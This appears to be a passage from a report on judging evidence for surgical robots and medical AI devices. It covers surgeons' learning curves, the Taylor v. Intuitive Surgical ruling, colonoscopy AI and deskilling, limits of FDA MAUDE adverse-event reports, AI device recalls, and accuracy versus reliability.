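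Other surgeons may learn to control the cancer sooner. *The Surgical Learning Curve for Biochemical Recurrence After Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2022) covered 8,101 patients and 46 surgeons. An estimated 82.0% of men were free of recurrence after five years if their surgeon had done 10 earlier robotic operations, compared with 82.7% for 250 operations and 84.8% for 1,000. The relationship with experience was not statistically significant. One suggested explanation is that simulators and better teaching have flattened the curve. However, UroToday's *Positive surgical margins after anterior robot assisted radical prostatectomy* describes a study of 74 surgeons in which experience was significantly related to how often cancer cells remained at the edge of the removed tissue. A surgeon's learning may therefore affect a surrogate outcome such as this one without clearly affecting recurrence.

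The early phase also looks fairly safe in bowel surgery. In *Clinical outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic colorectal surgery*, Rehman, Moussa and colleagues (2025) pooled six randomised trials and 17 observational studies from the period when surgeons were adopting the robot. They found no significant difference from keyhole surgery in deaths within 30 days, early complications, readmissions or repeat operations. They also reported fewer conversions to open surgery, but their odds ratio of 1.480 lies outside its own confidence interval (0.364 to 0.635) and is probably a misprint for 0.480, which is in the middle of that interval. Most of the studies were observational, so the early robotic results may look good partly because surgeons chose easy patients.

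### Testing too early, or testing only enthusiasts

A trial that begins soon after a technique arrives compares novices at the new method with experts at the old one. If Thompson and colleagues had stopped after 50 robotic operations, they would have found the robot worse on most of their measures. A trial that admits only enthusiasts with hundreds of cases has the opposite bias, because it measures results that most surgeons will never reach. Most of the robotic surgeons in the Medicare gallbladder records, for example, had fewer than ten such cases.

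ROLARR, the rectal cancer trial that found no significant difference in conversions between robotic and keyhole surgery, excluded beginners. Each surgeon needed to have done at least 30 rectal cancer operations, including at least ten by each method (Marshall, Holloway and Brown, 2011, *Statistical issues in the design of randomised surgical trials*). The researchers also balanced the two methods within each surgeon's list of patients, so that neither would get more of the surgeon's later, better-practised cases.

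The rule did not keep out everyone who was still learning. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, asked the surgeons roughly every three months how many operations of each kind they had done. The typical (median) patient's surgeon had already done 91 keyhole operations and 50 robotic ones. Corrigan and colleagues estimated how the robot's effect on conversions changed with the surgeon's robotic experience (ratios below 1 favour the robot).

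| Surgeon's earlier robotic operations | Odds ratio for conversion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

Their model amounts to this formula, where n is the number of earlier robotic operations:

odds ratio ≈ 0.40 × (68 ÷ n)^1.08

At the average experience of 68 operations, the odds ratio is 0.40, and each doubling of experience roughly halves it. The main analysis, which did not adjust for experience, gave an odds ratio of 0.61, with an interval from 0.31 to 1.21. More keyhole experience made no visible difference, which suggests the surgeons had already mastered that method.

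This is decent evidence that the robot helps practised surgeons avoid conversions, though it is weaker than a randomised comparison. ROLARR randomised patients but could not randomise surgeons' experience, so surgeons with 100 robotic operations may differ from those with 30 in other ways. There were also only 47 conversions, and the model used the same learning rate for every surgeon. However, Corrigan and colleagues planned the analysis in advance, and the estimates barely changed when they left out the most experienced surgeons. The later, larger REAL trial also found that the robot reduced conversions.

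A stricter minimum would have kept out more learners, but also left fewer surgeons for the trial and made the result apply to fewer surgeons elsewhere. Researchers can avoid some of this trade-off by recording experience and reporting results at several levels of it, as Corrigan and colleagues did.

Another solution is an expertise-based trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to surgeons who each perform only the operation they know best. No surgeon has to use an unfamiliar method, but a difference between the surgeons can look like a difference between the operations. This problem was extreme in the Brisbane prostate trial, where only one surgeon performed each method. An expertise-based trial needs many surgeons in each group so that individual differences average out. In ROLARR, each surgeon did both operations, which removes differences in general skill, but the surgeons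 still had less practice with the robot.

### Who must be warned: Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In September 2008, Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was his first unsupervised operation with it. Intuitive, the manufacturer, advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients who were obese or had already had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor weighed 280 pounds and had had three such operations. He suffered a torn rectum, respiratory failure and lasting disability, and died about four years later.

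Intuitive's training required only two supervised operations, after which Harrison allowed surgeons to operate alone. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts at the trial testified that surgeons need to do 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot.

The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, but the Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. Justice Owens (2017) wrote for the majority in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* that a manufacturer must also warn the hospital that buys the device. The hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot, and it cannot set sensible requirements without knowing the risks. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs an aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. The court also applied strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable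 for an inadequate warning even if it took reasonable care.

Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but argued that only the hospital could sue if Intuitive breached it. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law. The ruling rests on a Washington statute, and the court did not decide whether a manufacturer has a duty to train surgeons.

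Even so, the court's reasoning about hospitals applies well to evidence. A hospital that knows only that robotic surgery had good results in a trial cannot tell whether its own surgeons will get the same results after two supervised cases. A hospital buying an AI system likewise needs to know how much practice the doctors in the study had with it.

### Learning when to rely on an AI system

A doctor who uses an AI system has to learn which of its answers to overrule. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who corrects six of its ten errors but wrongly overrules two correct answers will get 94 cases right. A doctor who corrects two errors but wrongly overrules ten correct answers will get 82 right, eight fewer than if they had accepted every answer.

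Some of the best evidence on how users and AI affect each other comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while the AI marks possible growths. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

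Results in everyday practice are less consistent. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. With AI, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among the seven less experienced doctors. Among the six experienced ones it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which was not a significant change. Zhou's own hospital tried the technology for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with AI and 41.8% without. But Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, which compared 42 randomly selected centres that received the AI with 97 that did not. Detection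 rose with AI regardless of the doctor's skill.

All three used the same product, GI Genius, so knowing which product is used is not enough to predict how much it will help. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it, and some found its sound alerts disturbing. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from a British professional society, warns that people operating an AI system can also come to rely on it too much when they do not have to stay actively engaged.

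Researchers rarely know how long users need to learn how much to rely on an AI system. A Polish colonoscopy study excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the centre introduced AI, to give doctors time to get used to it. With 19 doctors at four centres, that was only about 20 examinations per doctor.

### Why a result belongs to a version

Pedersen and colleagues began their study in November 2021 and published it in June 2026. They tested only version 2 of the GI Genius software, and an experienced doctor who gained nothing from that version might benefit from the next one.

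Surgical researchers account for differences between versions even though robots change slowly. The study of 95 rectal operations with the da Vinci Xi left out four that the hospital had done with an earlier model, the da Vinci Si. If developers update an AI system during a trial, the overall result may not be accurate for any version. For example, if a system gets 80% of the first 500 cases right and, after an update, 90% of the next 500, its overall accuracy will be 85%, which is too high for the old version and too low for the new one.

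An update can also make some of what users have learned out of date. Suppose the old version misread ten scans in every hundred, nearly all of them blurred, so doctors learned to double-check blurred scans. The new version misreads only six, but four of those are sharp scans that the old one would have read correctly. Doctors who still check only the blurred scans will miss most of the new version's errors, even though it is more accurate overall.

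Developers can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, which takes little effort and shows which cases each version gets wrong. But this cannot show whether doctors will notice the new errors, so after a substantial update, a claim about doctors working with the system needs fresh evidence from doctors.

### Whether doctors lose skill, and why it matters for comparisons

The Polish study raised the possibility that AI makes doctors worse when they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from about three months before and after four centres introduced AI in late 2021. After its introduction, the AI was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

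| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

These figures show how a loss of skill could distort a claim that AI improves performance. A trial that began after the AI arrived would find a rate of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, a gain of 2.9 points. Compared with the doctors' earlier rate of 28.4%, however, the AI seems to have lowered the rate by 3.1 points. Neither difference is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials may come from control groups whose unaided performance had declined. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking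 whether the doctors in each trial's control group had been exposed to AI.

The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that heavier workloads might have tired the doctors or left them less time. But the doctors were no longer doing the programme's screening examinations, so their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

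The more serious concern is probably that the patients were somewhat younger in the second period, since adenomas are much less common in younger people. The analysis adjusted for age only by grouping patients as under 60 or 60 and over, which could leave some of the difference uncorrected. Zhou also points out that the study did not record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

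Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits. Either way, the growth is still missed when a patient is examined without AI. But habits may recover faster than lost skill, and Pedersen and colleagues' results fit a change of habit. Their doctors' unaided detection was not significantly different from before once they had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other days.

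The Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss. Experienced doctors went from 28.3% before using AI to 27.2% afterwards, and the confidence interval is compatible with a fall to about 23%. A third study, by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, is more reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 doctors for three years, and those who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, while those with lower detection rates showed no significant change. But the study took place at a single centre and, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out, developers of the AI system were on the research team. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

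The evidence that AI erodes medical skill is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such erosion only in the Polish study. Replying to letters about their paper, Budzyń and colleagues said they had meant to generate a hypothesis, which now needs rigorous trials.

If the effect is real, it would matter beyond colonoscopy, because professionals who rely on an AI system could become worse at working without it. The claim that AI outperforms them could then become true without any improvement in the AI. The loss of skill might be acceptable if the AI were always available and reliable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other parts of the job, as long as they keep enough skill to cope when the AI fails or misleads them.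 They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it.

Before it installs an AI system, a hospital can start recording how well its doctors perform without it. Otherwise it may never know, because anyone it tests later will already have used the system.

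## Counting harms: adverse-event reports and missing denominators

A hospital can measure how often its doctors find growths during colonoscopies because it has a record of every one. Serious injuries involving one kind of device are too rare for most hospitals to learn much from their own cases, so the FDA collects reports of them in a public database called MAUDE. Researchers, lawyers and journalists have used these reports to argue that surgical robots and AI devices are dangerous, and companies have used them to argue that they are safe.

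The number of reports about a device depends on how often people use it and on how much of the harm they report:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Comparing a device with human professionals requires the number of harms per use, but MAUDE supplies only the number of reports. The denominator, the number of uses, has to come from another source. Nobody knows what share of harms is reported, and some reports describe injuries that the device did not cause.

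### How an injury reaches MAUDE

Suppose a surgeon operating with a robot burns a patient's bowel without noticing, and the patient comes back three days later with a serious infection. The hospital then has to connect the infection with the operation. Such delays are common. In the death reports from 2000 to 2012 that Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed, about three-quarters of the patients died after the operation and about one in six died during it.

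The staff must then decide whether the robot was involved, because a hospital has to report only deaths and serious injuries related to a device. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the federal rules a user's mistake can make an event reportable, just as a defect can. In practice, it is hard to judge whether the robot was involved. HospiMedica's *Robotic Surgery Complications Extensively Underreported* gives the example of a surgeon who cuts the aorta, the body's main artery, because the robot gives no sense of how firm the artery is. One hospital might blame the surgeon and another the robot.

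Records from Pennsylvania suggest how much this decision affects the counts. Hospitals there also report safety events to a state agency, including complications unrelated to equipment. In *Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, Dubeck found 177 reports between 2005 and March 2014 of patients injured during or after robotic surgery, ten of them fatally. The hospitals attributed only one to equipment. In MAUDE, Alemzadeh and colleagues found that 62% of the injury reports up to 2012 involved a device malfunction. The most likely explanation is that hospitals seldom treat an injury as device-related unless something visibly broke.

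If the hospital decides that the robot was involved, it has ten working days to report. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but a serious injury only to the manufacturer, unless it doesn't know who that is. It doesn't have to report malfunctions.

The manufacturer then decides for itself whether to report the event to the FDA. It must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It usually has 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Most injuries are reported this way, which helps explain why manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected. Companies therefore write most of the official accounts of what went wrong with their own products. They have an interest in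 what those accounts conclude, but they are also best able to examine a broken instrument.

Some injuries go unreported at each step. Suppose that of 100 injuries involving a device, staff recognise its possible role in 50, hospitals report 25 of those and the manufacturer passes on 20. If a newspaper story then prompts hospitals to report all 50, and the manufacturer passes on the same proportion as before, it will pass on 40. The number of reports doubles even though the device's safety has not changed.

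Other events never appear in MAUDE even though the manufacturer has told the FDA about them. The FDA can exempt companies from the ordinary reporting rules, and it formerly let some of them send summaries instead of individual reports. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)* warned that the database may not include reports made under such exemptions. If a company had put 500 similar faults in one of these summaries, someone searching MAUDE might have found none of them. A related arrangement lets manufacturers group certain malfunctions into one report, so one entry may stand for many faults. It covers 552 of the 903 AI devices examined in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

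### Why a report cannot establish the cause

The FDA does not extensively check the reports it receives, according to its *Device Adverse Event Overview*. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* adds that cause and effect are especially hard to establish when nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device.

The reports often contain too little information. Alemzadeh and colleagues found no stated cause in 31% of the death reports up to 2012. Reporters attributed half of the deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. Alemzadeh and colleagues also found 160 reports in which the reporter described an injury but filed the event as "malfunction" or "other".

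Even a detailed report may describe several causes. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot shut down with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon moved the camera by hand and continued instead of switching to another method. The operation became very long, gas leaked from the patient's body cavity and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues blamed the faulty part, poor emergency training and possibly the surgeon's decision. This case would appear in both a count of device failures and a count of human errors.

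### Late and missing reports about the da Vinci

KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* describes how, in 2013, Cooper and colleagues checked whether injuries that had appeared in court cases and newspapers had also been reported to the FDA. The agency's MAUDE database contained 245 da Vinci cases from nearly 12 years, 71 of them deaths and 174 nonfatal injuries. Another eight cases had not been properly reported, including five for which nobody had filed a report. One patient was injured in 2009 and died, but the FDA received a matching report only in 2010, two weeks after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the case.

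Intuitive said the study gave the misleading impression that the company had systematically failed to report events on time. The company said that it could report an event only after learning of it, and that it made every effort to include old events. It also challenged the researchers to study underreporting in open and keyhole surgery in the same way.

Eight cases can't show how many reports are missing overall. Most injuries don't lead to a court case or a newspaper story, and those that do are probably the most likely to be reported. Gaps even among these cases are a bad sign, but they don't show who was at fault. If a hospital never told Intuitive about an injury, the company may have had nothing to report. Intuitive's challenge was also reasonable, because an injury that a surgeon causes with ordinary instruments may never appear in MAUDE.

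Records kept by hospitals and by Intuitive give some idea of how much goes unreported. Alemzadeh and colleagues found reports of malfunctions in 0.46% of robotic operations, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged about 3%. Some of that gap is legitimate, since a manufacturer need not report a fault that could never cause serious harm. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, describes an analysis of Intuitive's data on 1.84 million operations worldwide in 2022 with its X and Xi models. Surgeons abandoned 0.07% of these operations, or 70 per 100,000. The rate of abandoned operations in MAUDE reports on da Vinci surgery from 2015 to 2025 is 2.1 per 100,000. The definitions may differ, but a gap of more than thirtyfold makes it unsafe to treat MAUDE as a complete count.

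### Why the da Vinci figures show neither a trend nor a ranking

Two studies have divided the number of da Vinci reports in MAUDE by an estimated number of operations. Alemzadeh and colleagues covered 2000 to 2013, when the reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covered January 2015 to June 2025.

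| | Alemzadeh and colleagues | Hsieh and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,624 | 66,651 |
| Estimated operations | 1.75 million | 15.9 million |
| Reports per 100,000 operations | about 609 | 420 |
| Reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations | 83 | 58 |

The two studies in the table almost certainly counted operations in different places, so the table doesn't show that robotic surgery became about 30% safer. Alemzadeh and colleagues set out to count operations in the United States. The later study's 15.9 million must be a worldwide figure, given Intuitive's totals. The company counted just over 20 million operations worldwide by the end of 2025, about 1.6 million of them in the second half of that year, which puts the total at about 18.4 million by mid-2025. If 15.9 million had taken place in the United States alone since 2015, only about 2.5 million would be left for every earlier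 operation and every operation abroad, and the American operations in the earlier study would account for most of those.

MAUDE is an American database, and the duty to report falls on hospitals in the United States. If 70% of the 15.9 million operations and all the reported injuries and deaths occurred there, the American rate would be 58 ÷ 0.70, or 83 per 100,000, the same as in the earlier study. The 70% is invented, and the correction would be smaller if some of the reports came from abroad, but the choice of denominator could account for the whole improvement.

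The denominator for 2004 to 2009 is also imprecise, because Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated the number of operations by measuring bar charts in Intuitive's investor presentations. Where sources disagreed or gave only worldwide totals, they used the highest number so that their rates would be minimum estimates.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. Two-thirds of the injury reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues counted over 14 years reached the FDA in 2013 alone. But when they grouped injuries and deaths by the year of the operation, the rate was fairly steady from 2007 onwards, so many of the reports received in 2013 must have concerned older operations. The FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery early in 2013. In 2012, Intuitive also changed how it reported broken instruments, and reports of these rose suddenly afterwards.

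Grouping events by the year of the operation makes the latest years look safer until the late reports arrive. In November 2013, Intuitive published an analysis, described by Dubeck, in which the rate of adverse events had fallen since 2010. The analysis grouped events by date and divided them by the number of operations worldwide, so reports that had not yet arrived could explain some or all of the fall.

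Hsieh and Huang also compared the single-port da Vinci model, the SP, with the X and Xi. The SP passes the camera and all the instruments through one opening. Per operation, injuries were reported 29.9 times as often with the SP, deaths 6.2 times as often, and switches to another method 9.4 times as often. Differences this large deserve investigation, but they don't show that the SP is 30 times as dangerous.

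Surgeons may use the SP for different operations than the older models. Between 2007 and 2013, reported deaths per operation were nine times as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in the other specialties that used surgical robots, a larger ratio than the one between the SP and the older models. Surgeons may also have had less practice with the SP, and the manufacturer may have followed SP patients more closely. Closer follow-up would inflate the injury ratio more than the death ratio, because hospitals are less likely to overlook a death, and the injury ratio is in fact larger. Hsieh and Huang call for a prospective registry, which could record every SP operation and its type.

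When the number of procedures is unknown, some researchers divide by the number of reports instead. *The role of manufacturer and user facility database in evaluating BPH* (Chughtai, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 articles on prostate procedures that relied on MAUDE and found that nine had calculated rates this way. The result can be far higher than the rate per operation. Injuries made up 13% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues found, but the reported injuries amounted to 0.08% of operations.

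A count of operations may not be the right denominator either. *Robotic stapler use* found 109 reports of complications with staplers attached to surgical robots, but nobody knew how many robotic operations had involved one. The FDA states in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that MAUDE data are not intended for calculating rates, following rates over time or comparing devices. Alemzadeh and colleagues also warned against using the data to compare robotic surgery with other surgery. MAUDE is better suited to finding previously unknown faults, for which a handful of reports can be enough.

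### TruDi before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared reports to the FDA before and after AI was added to the system. The FDA received eight reports in about three years without AI, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the following four years or so, it received at least 100, and at least ten people were injured. Most of those injuries allegedly happened after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.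 One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued. One lawsuit alleges that the product was arguably safer before the AI was added, and that Acclarent had set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon did both operations, which makes it harder to tell whether the device or the surgeon contributed to the injuries.

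Reuters did not say how many operations used TruDi in either period, so the rise from eight reports to 100 does not show whether reports became more frequent per operation. The table assumes surgeons used TruDi 10,000 times before it had AI, and shows what the reports would mean under two invented figures for its use afterwards.

| | Before AI | After AI, modest growth | After AI, rapid growth |
|---|---|---|---|
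| Operations (invented) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Reports per 10,000 operations | 8 | 20 | 5 |

The rate of reports would have risen by a factor of 2.5 with modest growth in use, but fallen by more than a third with rapid growth. The rates before and after the change would be equal if surgeons had used TruDi 12.5 times as often afterward. Growth that large would not be absurd for a new surgical technology, since robotic operations in the United States grew tenfold in seven years.

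A higher rate would still not prove that the AI was responsible, because surgeons may have begun to report more after hearing of the lawsuits, or the company may have changed other parts of the software in the same update. Integra's position also has a weakness, because a lack of evidence for a causal link does not show that the system is safe when nobody has published the data that could reveal such a link. The company or its customers could help settle this by publishing the number of operations with and without the AI, and by comparing the instrument positions that TruDi displayed with the true ones.

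### Faults that MAUDE misses in AI devices

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. An AI device is often a large machine with some AI inside, so a report about a broken cable counts towards the total just as one about a wrong diagnosis does.

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices. It classified 108 (25%) as potentially related to the AI, while 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The AI could therefore have contributed to as many as 60% of the events, or to far fewer than 25%, since the 108 were only possible cases.

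Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two-thirds were about two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. They don't conclude that these products are bad, because the makers may have been more diligent about reporting. Basic facts were missing more often than in reports about devices in general. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22%, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event.

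The labels were unreliable as well. Reporters had classified only two events as deaths, both in reports about the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other there was no indication that the device was involved. Some of the events labeled as glucose monitor malfunctions were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

In another case, a system for analysing blood flow to the heart gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues think that "injury" was the wrong label because the device did not cause the harm. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to find software bugs. But if the company claimed that its service outperforms cardiologists, the analyst's mistake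 should count against it, because the service as a whole gave the patient the wrong answer.

Babic and colleagues' most important objection is that some AI faults cannot appear in a report about one patient. Suppose a device gives an 80% chance of disease to a patient who turns out not to have it. The device may be working perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but no doctor of the 70 healthy patients could have known that from a single case.

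The same is true of a device that makes more errors for one ethnic group than for another, or that gets worse when a hospital's patients change. A device trained mostly on younger patients may gradually become less accurate as a town's population ages, without any single event that someone could report.

Doctors may also stop using a bad AI system without telling anyone. If a tool for prioritising emergency patients gives poor advice, staff may learn to ignore it, and being unhelpful is not a reportable fault. MAUDE would then contain no reports about the tool, just as it would if the tool were excellent.

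Where reports exist, outsiders often have to rely on the manufacturer to explain them. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one such event, that some of the other incidents involved the display of data rather than the AI, and that no patient was harmed. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Medtronic may be right, but a hospital could not check its account from the public reports.

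### Recalls and the clinical evidence behind AI devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than an adverse-event report, because it means that a company has decided to correct or withdraw a product, or that the FDA has ordered it to. AI devices often enter the market with little evidence behind them, so researchers have asked whether poorly tested devices are recalled more often. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which rarely requires a trial in patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only six of the summaries included data from a randomised trial, and only three reported patient outcomes.

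TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* describes a 2025 study by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Yale. They linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The researchers suggested the clearance process may overlook early failures.

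The timing of recalls is weaker evidence than it seems, because so many AI devices are new. The number the FDA has authorised doubled between 2022 and early 2026. A device cleared six months ago can't have been recalled in its third year, so early recalls will make up a large share of all recalls in a group with many recent devices, even if the group is no less safe. The review of 691 devices found that 5.8% had been recalled, and described this as lower than the rate for 510(k) devices without AI. This seems to contradict the evidence from timing, but newness may help explain it too, because recent devices have had less time to be recalled at all. A fair comparison would follow AI and other devices for the same length of time after clearance.

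The 2025 study also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, but if large companies sell to more hospitals, more people are also in a position to notice a fault. Recall studies usually count devices without counting how often people used them.

Ren and colleagues did allow for differences in time on the market. They followed 903 AI devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. The unadjusted figures suggest that clinical testing matters a great deal:

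| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Adjusting for other characteristics made the difference much smaller. Devices with missing information were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, but Ren and colleagues still described the risk as increased because they had decided that an 80% probability of the true ratio being above 1 was enough. Researchers usually require a much higher probability.

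Recalls were most strongly associated with hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with a machine and 2.1% of software-only devices, and the adjusted ratio was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Some recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have had little to do with AI. With only 43 recalls, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of clinical testing. Its results are compatible with untested devices being much riskier, but are not good evidence of it.

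MAUDE also predicted recalls poorly in Ren and colleagues' data. The researchers could match only 14 of the 43 recalled devices to any MAUDE report. They searched by device and manufacturer name, which may have missed some reports, but anyone who took an empty search result as a sign of safety would have been wrong about most of the recalled devices.

### What a usable record of harm needs

For AI software, the number of uses is the easiest missing figure to obtain, because a program can log every case it handles. The log should also record the version and the type of case, so that an analyst can calculate a separate rate for each. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions of its use. These reports would help an analyst see whether a rise in errors followed an update or a move to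 different patients.

A record also needs a finer measure of severity than MAUDE's categories of malfunction, injury and death. If it distinguished between a repeated scan, a longer hospital stay and permanent disability, a hospital could see whether a new system had replaced many small harms with a few severe ones. The record should also include near misses. In both of MAUDE's reports about a system that lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely, the system failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Neither patient was seriously harmed, but another patient easily could have been.

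The hardest part is counting the professionals' harms in the same way. Suppose an AI system causes 50 serious harms in 100,000 cases, and doctors working without it cause 100 in the same number of cases. If the hospital detects 60% of the AI's harms because it is watching the new system closely, but only 10% of the doctors', it will record 30 for the AI and 10 for the doctors. The AI will then look three times as dangerous as the doctors, although it caused half as many harms. The bias could also favour the AI, if patients complain about doctors but never learn that a program was involved in their care.

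A hospital can reduce this problem by drawing random samples of cases handled by the AI system and by doctors, whether or not anyone complained, and following all the patients for the same length of time. Reviewers who don't know who or what handled each case can then judge what harm occurred, using the same definitions for both groups. They will still miss harms that the records don't show, but they are much less likely to miss harms more often in one group than in the other.

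## Rare failures: how many cases a reliability claim needs

A hospital can count harms fairly and still have too few to compare. If doctors' mistakes kill one patient in 10,000, a study of 1,000 patients treated with an AI system will probably record no such deaths, even if the system's mistakes kill patients at five times that rate.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is how often a system is right on average, while reliability is how rarely it fails badly, across all the conditions it meets and over time. In a made-up example, doctors and an AI system read the same 10,000 scans, 500 of which come from an old scanner.

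| | Doctors | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,500 ordinary scans | 950 (10%) | 400 (4%) |
| Errors on 500 scans from the old scanner | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) |
| All errors | 1,000 (10%) | 600 (6%) |
| Errors that seriously harm a patient | 20 | 60 |

The AI system gets 94% of its answers right and the doctors get 90%, but the system seriously harms three times as many patients. A hospital that owned only the old scanner would be much better off with the doctors. An average can also hide bad periods. A system that is 97% accurate for eleven months and 61% accurate in the twelfth still averages 94% for the year.

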